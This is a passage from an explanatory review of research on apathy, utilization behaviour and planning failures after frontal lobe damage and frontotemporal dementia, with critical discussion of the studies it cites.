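| Initiation | "I set goals for myself" | 15 | 5 |
| Emotional | "I become emotional easily when watching something happy or sad on TV" | 10 | 5 |
| Executive | "I find it difficult to keep my mind on things" | 5 | 20 |
| Total | | 30 | 30 |

Both pass the cutoff, but only Anna has lost much of her drive. Ben mainly has trouble concentrating and planning. Dickson and Husain (2022), in *Are there distinct dimensions of apathy?*, warn that the executive questions can make someone with these problems look apathetic.

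Measured apathy also depends on who rates it. Lansdall, Coyle-Gilchrist and colleagues (2017) studied 149 patients and 50 healthy people in *Apathy and impulsivity in frontotemporal lobar degeneration syndromes*. The patients had the behavioural or language variants of frontotemporal dementia, or one of two related diseases that also impair movement. On a scale from 18 to 72, carers rated the patients' apathy at 48 on average, while the patients rated their own at 36. Healthy people scored about 25 whoever did the rating.

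Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The social dimension of apathy*, collected self-ratings from 11,243 people, including 89 with frontotemporal dementia. Those 89 averaged 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, the same as healthy people. Either this group had little apathy, which would be surprising in this disease, or many of them did not recognise it. Carers' ratings are probably more useful, although a carer's own distress can influence them.

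### Apathy without depression, and depression without apathy

The symptoms of apathy and depression overlap, and many people have both. Steffens and colleagues describe differences that a doctor can look for over time. Apathy tends to get worse as dementia advances, while depression can fluctuate and respond to treatment. A depressed person may still value friends but lack the drive to see them, whereas an apathetic person no longer sees the point of having them. Confusing the two could do harm, because case reports describe common antidepressants causing or worsening apathy.

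Lansdall and colleagues looked for the distinction using principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. Patients' ratings of their apathy fell into one group with their ratings of depression, low energy and loss of pleasure. Carers' ratings of apathy mostly fell into a separate group with the loss of everyday skills.

Among the 70 patients who also had brain scans, those who rated themselves as more apathetic and depressed had more damage to the fibres that carry signals for movement. Those whose carers reported more apathy and loss of everyday skills had more shrinkage in the caudate, putamen, thalamus and several areas of the cortex.

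This evidence that apathy and depression are separate may be weaker than it looks, because only the patients filled in the depression questionnaire. The analysis may therefore have separated what patients noticed from what carers noticed. Lansdall and colleagues suggest that the patients were aware of their movement problems but had little insight into their mental decline, which would also explain the scan results.

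Individual patients are more convincing evidence that apathy and depression can occur separately. KD, for instance, was clearly apathetic but not depressed. Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that depression can also occur without much apathy. Their 1,324 participants with depression averaged 1.5 for apathy, compared with 1.4 in healthy people. However, the depression group included people with mild symptoms and people who simply reported taking antidepressants, and its average age was only 22.

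### Levy and Dubois's three forms

Levy and Dubois, the neurologists who classed auto-activation deficit as the most severe kind of apathy, described two other forms in the same 2006 paper. Depending on the form, a man might stop cooking because a good meal no longer attracts him, because he can't plan the steps, or because he doesn't get up unless someone tells him to. They proposed a different site of damage for each form.

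| Form of apathy | What fails | Proposed site of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Connecting feelings about an outcome with action | Underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, or the lower striatum and pallidum |
| Cognitive | Planning and keeping track of the steps | Dorsolateral frontal cortex or the upper caudate |
| Auto-activation | Starting thoughts and actions without a prompt | Globus pallidus on both sides |

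KD is hard to place in this scheme. He had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides and showered only when told to, which suggests auto-activation deficit. But his tests showed an impaired response to money, which belongs with the emotional form. The patients with auto-activation deficit in the handgrip experiment had the same mixture of problems.

Later questionnaire studies support only part of the division. Dickson and Husain found reasonable evidence for separate problems with emotion and with starting activities, but they doubted that executive problems are a form of apathy. Poor planning and apathy can each occur without the other. When other researchers first tested the Dimensional Apathy Scale on healthy people, its parts accounted for only 29% of the variation in answers. Scores for executive problems and poor initiation were also strongly correlated (0.65).

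Zhao and colleagues got a very different result when they gave 479 healthy adults 60 questions taken from three scales. The answers fell into five groups: activity, interest, social life, emotion and executive problems. Executive problems were barely correlated with the other four (−0.11 to 0.17). If that is right, poor planning and loss of drive are separate reasons why someone might fail to pursue a goal. But the participants were healthy, and they rated their own concentration rather than taking a planning test.

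The study's main argument was that withdrawal from other people should count as a separate form of apathy. In the survey behind the 2021 criteria, only 59% of 143 experts had agreed with this, compared with at least 86% for each of the three areas included in the criteria. Zhao and colleagues found that the social questions formed a separate group in healthy people, in people with depression and in 1,154 neurological patients.

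In the patients, though, the social, emotional and behavioural forms of apathy correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.77, so someone with one form usually had the others too. The patients' questionnaire had no questions about executive problems, so their results cannot show whether such problems are part of apathy.

Comparing diseases that damage different areas offers some support for Levy and Dubois. Quaranta, Marra and colleagues (2012), in *Different Apathy Profile in Behavioral Variant of Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer's Disease*, compared patients whose apathy was about equally severe. Those with frontotemporal dementia more often failed to start things, showed little emotion and lost interest in friends and family than those with Alzheimer's. *Quantity and Quality Matter* cites a study in which emotional apathy was more prominent in early frontotemporal dementia and executive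 problems in late Alzheimer's. But both diseases affect large parts of the brain, so comparing them can't test the proposed sites as precisely as studying small strokes can.

### Apathetic and impulsive at once

Apathy and impulsivity often occur together in frontotemporal disorders, even though apathetic people do too little and impulsive people act too readily. Carers reported apathy in 62% of Lansdall and colleagues' patients and disinhibition in 34%, and the two fell into the same groups in the statistical analysis. Carers who rated a patient as more apathetic also tended to report more disinhibition, odd eating and repetitive behaviour, and patients who rated themselves as more apathetic also rated themselves as more impulsive.

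Lansdall and colleagues found nearly the same groups when they left out the healthy participants, so the result does not come merely from comparing patients with healthy people. The patients also did badly on tests of self-control, taking an average of about 440 milliseconds to cancel a movement, compared with 181 in healthy people.

The researchers suggest that apathy and impulsivity may have a common cause in the brain, or that the disease may damage separate systems at about the same time. The second explanation would also account for why both were worse in patients with more severe disease. Some patients also pick up and use whatever objects are near them, which suggests that part of the problem lies in whether the patient or a nearby object prompts an action. *The Cambridge Questionnaire for Apathy and Impulsivity Traits (CamQUAIT)*, from April 2026, introduces a questionnaire that covers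 both problems because they so often occur together in these diseases.

### Gene carriers before the dementia

Patients have usually been ill for years by the time they reach a clinic, which makes it hard to tell what failed first. Inherited mutations in three genes cause about a fifth of frontotemporal dementia cases, so researchers can avoid this problem in affected families by following relatives who carry a mutation before they become ill.

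In *Apathy in presymptomatic genetic frontotemporal dementia predicts cognitive decline*, Malpetti, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied 304 people who carried mutations that cause frontotemporal dementia but did not have dementia, and 296 relatives without the mutations. The carriers were in their mid-forties on average, about 14 years younger than the usual age of onset in their families. Over two years, people close to the participants rated their apathy. The participants also took the Digit Symbol test, which measures a mixture of speed, attention and short-term memory by having people use a key to match symbols to digits as fast as possible.

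At the start, the carriers did as well on the test as their relatives and were only slightly more apathetic. Over the next two years, the carriers' apathy increased and their test scores fell, while their relatives stayed about the same. Depression did not seem to explain the apathy. Among the 43 carriers with some signs of depression, the more depressed ones were not significantly more apathetic, though this group was small.

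Carriers who were more apathetic at the start declined faster on the test (standardised effect −0.40, where 0 means no relationship). Carriers who began with lower test scores did not become apathetic significantly faster (−0.14). Malpetti and colleagues concluded that apathy predicts cognitive decline and not the other way round. But the study did not show that the two effects differ, and lower scores might still weakly predict a faster rise in apathy.

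Apathetic people may not work as fast as they can on the test, so their scores could fall even if their abilities had not changed. If this were the whole explanation, the more apathetic carriers should have scored clearly lower from the beginning, and they did not. But their apathy grew during the study, so declining effort could still explain some of the later fall.

Other studies of carriers suggest that their thinking also starts to change early. *Elucidating the Neurobiological Underpinnings of Mild Behavioral Impairment in Tauopathies*, a review from April 2026, cites research in which apathy and disinhibition were the most common first symptoms in carriers who became ill, followed by problems with memory and fluency. However, a family can easily see that someone has stopped going out, while a small loss of reasoning shows up only on a test. *An update on genetic frontotemporal dementia*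 reports abnormal test results about five years before the expected start of the disease.

*Longitudinal cognitive biomarkers predicting symptom onset in presymptomatic frontotemporal dementia* describes 46 mutation carriers tested every two years for four years. Eight became ill during that time. Five had a *MAPT* mutation and declined in language, attention, executive function, social understanding and memory. The other three had a *GRN* mutation and declined in attention and executive function. With so few people, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but both were losing cognitive abilities as well as drive.

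### Shared cause or early warning

The link between apathy and later decline has two possible explanations. Drive and thinking may depend on the same brain tissue, so that the same damage weakens both, and apathy appears first only because families notice it sooner. Or the disease may begin in areas that matter more for drive and then spread to areas that matter more for thinking, which would make apathy an early warning of wider damage. Patients would have a period when their drive had failed but their thinking was still largely intact only if the second explanation is right.

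The brain scans in Malpetti and colleagues' study fit the second reading somewhat better. Carriers with less grey matter in the frontal lobes and cingulate cortex became apathetic faster. The link was not significant in the temporal lobes, parietal lobes or deeper structures. Lower test scores, by contrast, were associated with less grey matter in almost every region the researchers measured, in both carriers and relatives. But the researchers did not show that the frontal and cingulate links with apathy were stronger than the others, and carriers who lost frontal tissue faster during the study did not become apathetic any faster.

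Among people who are already ill, apathy and thinking ability are only loosely related. In Lansdall and colleagues' patients, a group of carers' ratings that covered apathy and the loss of everyday skills correlated at −0.34 with scores on a general cognitive test, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in those scores. However, these patients had clearly lost mental ability, averaging 65 out of 100 on the test compared with 96 in healthy people. Steffens and colleagues cite a study of older people with depression, in which those with more severe depression did worse on executive tests. This link was no longer significant once the researchers took apathy into account, which suggests that executive problems were more closely connected to apathy than to the severity of depression.

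Apathy itself may also speed up the decline, perhaps because people stop doing things that keep their minds active. Malpetti and colleagues suggest that treating apathy might therefore slow the loss of ability. An observational study cannot show whether it would, because the same underlying disease could be causing both the apathy and the decline.

Apathy is linked to worse outcomes in other conditions too. Steffens and colleagues report that memory-clinic patients with apathy had about twice the usual risk of developing dementia. *Prognostic importance of apathy in syndromes associated with frontotemporal lobar degeneration* (Lansdall, Coyle-Gilchrist and colleagues, 2019) followed 124 patients for two and a half years and linked apathy to a higher risk of death.

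Alzheimer's disease gives weaker evidence than frontotemporal dementia that drive can fail separately from intelligence, because it usually damages memory early. About half of people with Alzheimer's are apathetic, compared with 62% to 89% of those with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. Huntington's disease, which is inherited and destroys much of the striatum, often causes apathy along with slowed thinking and executive problems. Damage to the brain's small blood vessels can cause apathy by cutting connections between the frontal lobes and deeper structures, but it often slows thinking as well. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 75 patients with this damage averaged 85 out of 100 on a general cognitive test, compared with 97 for healthy people.

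Gene carriers offer the best chance of finding out whether drive fails first, but the Digit Symbol test is a poor measure of fluid intelligence. Researchers would learn more by giving carriers an untimed version of Raven's Matrices every year, starting before any apathy appears. If a carrier's scores stayed level for several years after they stopped doing things unprompted, that would be much stronger evidence that drive fails first than a family's memory of the order of changes.

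## Patients whose actions are set by the objects around them

Some people with frontotemporal dementia do little on their own initiative, yet pick up and use whatever is within reach. The French neurologist François Lhermitte had already seen this in patients with damaged frontal lobes, and named it utilization behaviour in the early 1980s. *Les phénomènes de dépendance à l'environnement* (Jarry, Le Gall and colleagues, 2017) describes how he tested for it. He showed the patient ordinary objects, such as a carafe of water and a glass, or a box of matches and a candle, and put them in the patient's hands. He gave no instructions and did not answer questions.

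The patients used the objects competently. If matches fell out of the box, a patient might tidy them away before lighting one. Some hesitated and asked what Lhermitte wanted. They could also refuse, as men did when he offered them a make-up kit. He took this as evidence that they were making decisions and not just showing a reflex. When he asked why they had used the things, most gave a sensible answer. One said, "You gave me objects," and thought it obvious that he was meant to use them.

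Lhermitte then told the patients not to use the objects and tried again. Most could repeat the instruction, but they used the objects anyway. Nearly 100 people without brain damage took the same test, and none of them used the objects. Lhermitte's behaviour puzzled them, and they usually guessed that he was testing the feeling in their palms.

Many patients also copied him. When he saluted, made the sign of the cross or remarked that he preferred winter to summer, they did the same, often even after he had told them not to. He tried this on more than 200 healthy people, aged two to over 80, and none imitated him. The children mostly ignored him, while adults said afterwards they had thought he was a madman or a clown.

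To see whether the same thing happened outside the examination room, Lhermitte observed two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, an apartment and a gift shop. *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (Lhermitte, 1986) reports that they behaved as though each place contained an order to respond to it. When he described his home as a museum, they looked closely at the furniture and commented on every picture. He called the condition environmental dependency syndrome.

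The two patients responded differently, and Lhermitte thought their personalities affected what they did. A later case suggests that a person's past matters too. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, describe a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes. When doctors brought the patient into a lecture room with a board and pens, the patient began teaching them as if they were pupils.

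### How common the behaviour is

Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru (1986), in *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part I*, examined 40 patients who imitated, 35 who used objects, and 50 with other conditions for comparison. Of the 29 patients with damage confined to the frontal lobes, 96% imitated, used objects, or did both. Scans of 26 of them showed damage in the lower half of the front part of the frontal lobes, on one or both sides. They considered imitation the first stage of the disorder and using objects the next. They suggested that the parietal lobes drive responses to things a person sees and touches, and that the frontal lobes normally suppress these responses.

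Other researchers have found rates much lower than 96%. In *Imitation and utilization behavior*, De Renzi, Cavalleri and Facchini (1996) tested 52 patients with frontal damage. Of these, 39% imitated, but only two used objects. The damage in those who imitated was mainly on the inner and outer surfaces of the frontal lobes, whereas Lhermitte had claimed it was low down. Three patients without frontal damage also imitated, and all three had damage to structures deep in the brain. None of the patients with damage to the cortex further back imitated or used objects.

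*The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (Lagarde and colleagues, 2013) found the same imbalance in 39 people with frontotemporal dementia or progressive supranuclear palsy, a related disease that also impairs movement. Thirty-four imitated or grasped at things, but only two used objects.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers look for the behaviour. Iaccarino and colleagues cite a study that found utilization behaviour in 78% of patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and in none with Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers used patients' histories as well as tests. A family sees a patient surrounded by familiar things all day, whereas an examiner may try only a few objects. That group's patients also tended to be more severely ill.

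### Competing routines

Lhermitte's explanation leaves unclear why a patient would light the candle and not, for example, pour the water. The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a more detailed model in 1980 in which learned routines compete with one another.

A routine here is a practised sequence, such as striking a match or pouring a drink. It relies on more basic abilities, such as recognising an object and judging its distance. The sight of a suitable object activates the routine, more strongly if the object means more to the person. Since a pair of hands can usually do only one thing at a time, active routines inhibit one another until only one stays active. Norman and Shallice called this contention scheduling, and it is enough for most everyday activity.

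Automatic selection of routines sometimes isn't enough, because the situation is new, no routine is clearly stronger than the others, or the strongest habit is the wrong one. A supervisory attentional system, which depends mainly on the frontal lobes, then strengthens one routine or weakens another, but does not carry out the action itself.

Suppose a woman goes into her kitchen to take a tablet for a headache, and the kettle is next to a mug. She has made tea there thousands of times, so seeing the kettle activates her tea-making routine at a strength of, say, 6. Seeing the tablets activates the tablet-taking routine at only 4. Because she wants to get rid of the headache, her supervisory system adds 3 to the tablet routine, which wins by 7 to 6. Without those 3 points, she makes tea competently but still has the headache. Healthy people make the same kind of mistake when distracted.

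According to the model, patients use objects competently because the routines themselves are undamaged. The model also predicts that objects will influence patients most when they are not already busy with something else.

### Patient L.E.

Shallice and his colleagues doubted that Lhermitte's test was a fair way to look for the behaviour, because pouring water is a reasonable response when a doctor silently puts a carafe and a glass in someone's hands. *The origins of utilization behaviour* (Shallice, Burgess and colleagues, 1989) describes a patient, L.E., with damage low on the inner side of both frontal lobes. L.E. responded to Lhermitte's procedure, but also picked up and used irrelevant objects while working on other tasks, when nobody had drawn attention to them. Shallice and his colleagues called this the incidental form of the behaviour, to distinguish it from the induced form, in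 which a patient uses objects only when someone follows Lhermitte's procedure.

L.E. did this most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during those that involved looking at and handling things. Both findings fit the model, because people have no strong routine under way while they wait, and their hands are free while they listen. But neither is a strong test of it, since healthy people also fiddle with things while they wait and are less likely to pick up something else when their hands are busy. To distinguish fidgeting from real use, the researchers sorted the actions into toying, complex toying and coherent activity.

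Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, compared the two methods with a new one in 70 people: 25 with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back and 35 healthy. In the new method, the examiner asks the person to describe an everyday activity and, while they are talking, suddenly uncovers objects that may or may not belong to it. The idea is that talking about an action and seeing the objects for it activate the same routine. The new method brought out the behaviour efficiently, and whether it did so seemed to depend directly on what the task was about.

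The same group used all three methods again in *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena* (2011), with 60 patients, 30 of whom had frontal damage. Iaccarino and colleagues reported that 12 of those 30 used objects while describing an activity, three did so in Lhermitte's procedure, and none did so when the objects were just lying nearby. Unprompted use like L.E.'s therefore seems to be rare, at least after frontal injuries. The new method also has the weakness that Shallice criticised, perhaps to a greater degree, because a patient who is asked how to make coffee and then shown a coffee pot may think the examiner wants a demonstration.

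### Misreading the examiner

Besnard and colleagues took the patients' own explanations seriously and proposed what they called the social hypothesis, that patients use objects and copy gestures because they misunderstand what the examiner wants. On this account, when a doctor salutes, these patients take the gesture as a request to salute back, whereas a healthy person can see that it may not be one.

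The social hypothesis explains imitation better than Norman and Shallice's model does. Their model works well for well-practised actions such as pouring a drink, but a patient may copy a gesture they have never practised. The 2011 study also found that patients who depended on their surroundings did about as well on executive tests as those who did not, except that they took longer on the Stroop test. If a weak supervisory system were the whole problem, one would expect clearer differences.

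French researchers have found a similar dependence in patients' answers to impossible questions. Jarry and colleagues quote a patient who was told that a school had 2,537 pupils and 10 supervisors, then asked how old the head teacher was. He divided 2,537 by 10 and got 253.7, which was "much too much". So he multiplied the 10 supervisors by four, for their arms and legs, divided 2,537 by 40 and accepted the answer, 63.4. Another patient had to order the steps of changing a tyre, to which the examiner had added "ask for the bill" from a different activity. The patient ordered the real steps correctly and put the bill last, explaining that it was for the mechanic who had helped.

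Both patients could calculate or plan, and both checked that their answers were plausible, but neither objected to the question. A patient who cannot imagine that the examiner is setting a trap might answer this way. A study of two patients with frontal damage linked such answers to difficulty in working out other people's thoughts and intentions.

*Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia* (Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues, 2018) compared the two explanations directly, using clinical records of 32 patients in the early stages of the disease. During other parts of the examination, a clinician had put objects such as a pencil or a mobile phone on the desk without comment, and had clapped, slapped their own thighs and saluted. The patients also took executive tests and read short stories in which someone makes a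 tactless remark, judging whether the speaker meant it and how the other person felt.

Thirteen of the patients imitated and five used objects. Completing rules in the card sorting test was the most important predictor of imitation, and judging intentions in the stories also helped to predict it, though less. None of the tests predicted who would use objects, perhaps because only five patients did. Flanagan and colleagues concluded that executive problems and trouble reading intentions both contribute to imitation.

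The published figures give this conclusion less support than it needs. The software chose predictors from 12 measures in only 32 patients, which tends to make the chosen predictors look better than they are. The direction of the effects is also odd. The researchers scored imitation from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning none, and on that scale their figures imply that patients who were better at judging intentions imitated more. If the scale was reversed for the analysis, that problem disappears, but the figures then imply that patients who completed more card-sorting rules imitated more. The software prepares the data automatically and may have recoded some scores, which could explain the mismatch. Two earlier studies by Besnard's group found no link between imitation and reading intentions, although few of their patients had trouble reading intentions.

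Patients' responses to a clear instruction to stop may be more informative. Someone who has only misunderstood should stop for good. Four of Flanagan and colleagues' five object users did, as did five of the 13 patients who imitated. The fifth object user and the other eight imitators stopped but started again after a short interruption. Misunderstanding could explain the behavior of those who stopped for good, while those who started again seem more like people in whom an instruction soon loses its influence. But some patients may have thought that a new gesture meant a new test, since the clinicians had asked them to copy gestures and repeat words earlier in the same examination.

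The study also casts doubt on Lhermitte's view that imitation is an early stage of utilization. If it were, people who used objects should also have imitated, but two of the five did not. The scores for the two behaviours were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09).

### How it differs from apathy

The man with auto-activation deficit who stood holding his lawn mower could not start mowing unprompted. One of Lhermitte's patients might have mowed the lawn whether or not the grass needed cutting. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the first man's mowing routine did not become strong enough to start, even with the mower in his hands. In utilization behaviour, routines start easily, but the person's goals have too little influence on which one runs. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* accordingly classifies apathy, abulia and akinetic mutism as problems of initiation, and utilization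 and imitation behaviour as problems of disinhibition.

A patient who pours a glass of water looks like someone who wants a drink, and the patient may agree. Iaccarino and colleagues report that people with utilization behaviour see no conflict between their actions and their intentions and claim that they wanted to do what they did. People with alien limb syndrome, by contrast, disown the movement. The psychologist Chris Frith and his colleagues suggested that people experience an action as their own choice when it matches their goal, and notice a mistake when it doesn't. On this account, a patient without a clear goal has nothing for the action to conflict with, so picking up the glass does not feel like a mistake.

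Apathy and utilization behaviour can still occur in the same person, and the neurologist Gary Goldberg's account of the frontal lobes may explain why. He proposed that a system on their inner surface, which includes the cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area, guides self-started actions, while a system on the outer side guides responses to the surroundings. Damage to the inner system would reduce self-started actions and leave the patient's behaviour governed by the surroundings. Such a patient might sit still in a bare room but start using objects in a room full of them. A patient called C.U., who used objects after a stroke had damaged the supplementary motor area on both sides, fits this account. The account does not explain why the man with the lawn mower failed to respond to what he was holding, though his condition usually follows damage to the basal ganglia rather than the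 cortex.

Lhermitte later found the same behaviour, unexpectedly, in people with depression. He tested 60 patients on a psychiatric ward, and 18 people with major depression imitated him, used objects or did both. Depression often reduces people's drive, so even people without a known brain injury can do little unprompted and still respond too readily to what is around them.

### Whether these patients' intelligence was intact

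Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru concluded that the behaviour also required a loss of intellectual control, and they did not present their patients as people whose intellect had survived. The loss could mean that the patients reasoned less well, or only that they had stopped keeping a check on what they did. Only the second reading would make them clear examples of intelligence surviving while the pursuit of goals fails.

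Later results are evidence against general intellectual decline as the cause, though mostly in the case of imitation. Lagarde and colleagues found that patients' imitation scores were unrelated to their executive test scores, whereas grasping was related to all the executive tests except the Stroop. Jarry and colleagues suggest that both utilization and imitation can occur without any other problem on neuropsychological tests. But normal executive scores are not a measure of fluid intelligence, and many of the patients had dementia. Flanagan and colleagues' patients averaged about 24 out of 30 on a short screening test, which is consistent with mild dementia.

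The patients who gave serious answers to impossible questions are better evidence. Jarry and colleagues report that these patients' scores on cognitive tests were imperfect, but higher than those of other patients who easily rejected the questions as absurd. They were not the least able patients in the group, so low ability alone does not explain why they accepted the questions.

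## Three patients who could not carry out a list of errands

Lhermitte's patients responded too readily to the things around them. Shallice and Burgess, who had studied L.E.'s habit of picking up stray objects, later described people who failed to carry out their plans when nothing around them reminded them to. Their paper *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) reports tests of three adults whose head injuries had damaged the prefrontal cortex. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three scored above 112 on both the verbal and the practical parts of the Wechsler scale, higher than nearly 80% of people their age. They also did well on tests of perception and language, and two did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage. As with KD, though, the scores cannot rule out a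 decline from an even higher level.

### The two tests

Ordinary tests had missed the trouble these patients had in organising their daily lives, so Shallice and Burgess devised two new ones. In the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes to work on six simple tasks: two involve dictating a route, two doing sums and two writing down the names of pictures. There isn't enough time to finish everything. The person can switch tasks at any time but may not do two of the same kind in a row, and the earlier items in each task earn more points than the later ones.

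People therefore score higher if they do some of each task. Suppose the first ten items in each task earn two points each, later items earn one, and someone completes four items a minute. Spending fifteen minutes on one task would yield 60 items and 70 points. Spending two and a half minutes on each of the six tasks would also yield 60 items, but 120 points. The extra 50 points come from remembering to switch tasks, not from working faster or solving harder items.

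The Multiple Errands Test took place in Lamb's Conduit Street, a London shopping street near the National Hospital. Participants had to buy a brown loaf, a packet of pastilles and a few other things, be at a certain place at a certain time, and find out four pieces of information to send on a postcard. The rules included spending as little money as possible and entering a shop only to buy something.

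An observer counts four kinds of error: inefficiencies, such as going back to a shop for something the person could have bought the first time; broken rules, such as going into a shop just to look; misunderstood tasks; and tasks left undone or done badly. All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks.

In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel and colleagues (2007) gave close copies of both tests to a larger group in Iowa, using a shopping mall instead of the London street. They chose healthy participants who did not know the area, because most of the patients didn't either.

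| Group | People | Tasks attempted, Six Elements | Errors, Multiple Errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Healthy | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The patients with ventromedial damage made more than twice as many errors in the mall as healthy people, and tended to break more rules and leave more tasks undone. They did not make significantly more errors than the other prefrontal patients, so it is less certain that this part of the prefrontal cortex matters most. Among all the patients, neither IQ nor memory scores were significantly related to results on either test. Alderman and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, likewise found that patients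 did worse than healthy people even after adjusting for IQ.

However, healthy people also made several errors, and the groups did not differ significantly on the Six Elements Test. Tranel and colleagues doubted that either test was accurate enough to diagnose an individual patient.

### Intentions that do not come back

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that their patients could not bring back an earlier intention after a delay unless something in the situation pointed to it directly. They attributed this ability to the supervisory system. For example, seeing a baker's window may remind a man to buy the loaf, but to be at the meeting place at quarter past two, he has to think of looking at his watch without any such cue.

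A later study supports part of this account. In *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, Volle and colleagues (2011) tested 45 people with brain damage. Those with damage to the frontal pole, the very front of the frontal lobes, had trouble remembering to act at a set time.

But some patients also miss signals that do appear. Chau and colleagues describe Z.P., who had damage in a similar place, average or better general intelligence and a good memory for the past. He had to respond to an occasional cue while doing another task. He missed the cue more often than healthy people did, although he could repeat the instructions accurately. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* (Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues, 2014) reports the same difficulty in two head-injured patients who had been missing appointments. These patients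 had trouble acting on an intention whether the signal was an event or the passing of time.

An examiner can rule out poor memory more easily than lack of motivation, by asking the person to repeat the list and the rules. Someone who works too long at one task is at least willing to work, unlike the man who stood holding his lawn mower. But good results on other tests don't prove that motivation is normal, since patients with auto-activation deficit can also do well while an examiner urges them on. A patient might remember the other errands but not feel that they mattered enough to interrupt the one he was doing. KD understood that he was supposed to make as much money as possible but still waited for the green light.

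Researchers could investigate this by paying people more for switching. If patients then switched on time, they must have been able to recall the plan without help. A related experiment used the Hotel task, a more realistic version of the Six Elements Test. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, describe a short form in which people imagine they are trying out for a job at a hotel. They have nine minutes to divide between three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order, and cannot finish any of them. A clock faces away from them, but they may turn it round to check the time. The score is the total departure from an even split, in seconds:

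score = |time on job 1 − 180| + |time on job 2 − 180| + |time on job 3 − 180|.

A perfect score is 0. Someone who spends seven minutes on the name tags and two on the next job, and never starts the third, scores 240 + 60 + 180 = 480.

In an earlier version of the task, Manly and colleagues found that patients did better when they heard an occasional sound meant to break their concentration. The sound brought no reward and contained no instructions, so the patients must still have had the plan and cared enough to follow it once interrupted. This is the best evidence here for Shallice and Burgess's view, though a sound might also rouse a passive person much as a prompt does.

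Smith and colleagues doubt that there is one underlying fault. They gave 32 patients the Hotel task, questions about everyday situations, and a test of switching tasks after a long delay, which they designed to catch people who become absorbed in what they are doing. Patients had substantial problems on all three, and a loss of fluid intelligence did not explain them. But results on one test were not strongly related to results on the others, and the problems followed damage to many parts of the brain. Smith and colleagues suggest that complicated tasks have more parts that can go wrong. Their study excluded people with head injuries, so Shallice and Burgess could still be right about their own three patients.

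### Strategy application disorder and the architect P.F.

In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) gave this name to the condition of people who are disorganised and absent-minded, and who plan and decide badly in everyday life, despite normal results on traditional tests. He thought their main difficulty was with multitasking, though he acknowledged that good cases were rare. He linked multitasking to the anterior cingulate, the right dorsolateral frontal cortex and the area around the frontal pole, each contributing something different. Because results on multitasking tests could differ strikingly from results on card sorting and verbal fluency, he suggested that executive functions are not a single ability.

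P.F. was an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. Chau and colleagues report that he scored average or better on a wide range of tests, but he could no longer produce designs and had to retire. In a study published in 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman asked him and another architect of similar age and education to design a new layout for their laboratory.

P.F. understood the job, remarked that "this is a very simple problem", and used his professional knowledge skilfully to work out what the design had to achieve. But he did not start a preliminary design until two thirds of the way through the session, and then made little progress. He had only one job and it was in front of him, so a failure to recall a delayed intention is not a good explanation for his difficulty.

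Goel's explanation, in York University's *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, is that everyday problems are often ill-structured. A Raven's item has one correct answer among a fixed set, whereas someone giving a dinner has to decide how much they care about impressing the guest, whether to serve three courses or four, and whether to cook at all. Chau and colleagues cite a study that supports this distinction, in 18 patients with damage to the frontal pole. The patients generally did as well as healthy people on a standard planning puzzle with clear rules, but planned poorly when asked to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and money.

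Such patients may also have lost some reasoning ability. Chau and colleagues describe a test in which people see three letters and choose which of two other sets matches them better. The right answer may depend on an abstract pattern, such as the first and last letters sharing a colour and size. Patients whose damage included the outer part of the frontal pole did worse on this test than patients with damage elsewhere. Designing something may require a similar ability. If so, P.F.'s difficulty would partly reflect a loss of intelligence that his tests did not measure.

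### The frontal lobe paradox

Some patients with frontal damage do well in interviews and tests and can describe a sensible course of action, but then fail to carry it out at home. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. The usual explanation is that the examiner organises the work for them. In 1986 the neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested that the office itself might provide enough structure to hide a patient's problems.

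Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) argued that office testing misses such problems more because of the tests than because of the office. Traditional tests leave out abilities that everyday life requires, such as multitasking and remembering to do things later, which examiners could in principle test in an office. The Hotel task supports this view, because it reveals problems at an ordinary table. The Iowa results fit Mesulam's suggestion better, since the clear differences appeared in the mall, not at the desk. However, the examiner watched the desk test from another room, so the patients had little outside help there either, and a group of nine may have been too small to show a difference.

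Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the “frontal lobe paradox”*, proposes that clinicians add everyday tasks to their assessments. They could, for example, ask someone to make a cup of coffee without further guidance, and watch whether the person asks where the kitchen is, boils the water and finds a spoon. Elkana thinks clinicians can judge success or failure without knowing how other people perform on the task. But healthy people made errors in the mall, and an observer who did not know how common such errors are might mistake them for signs of brain damage.

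### Assessing mental capacity

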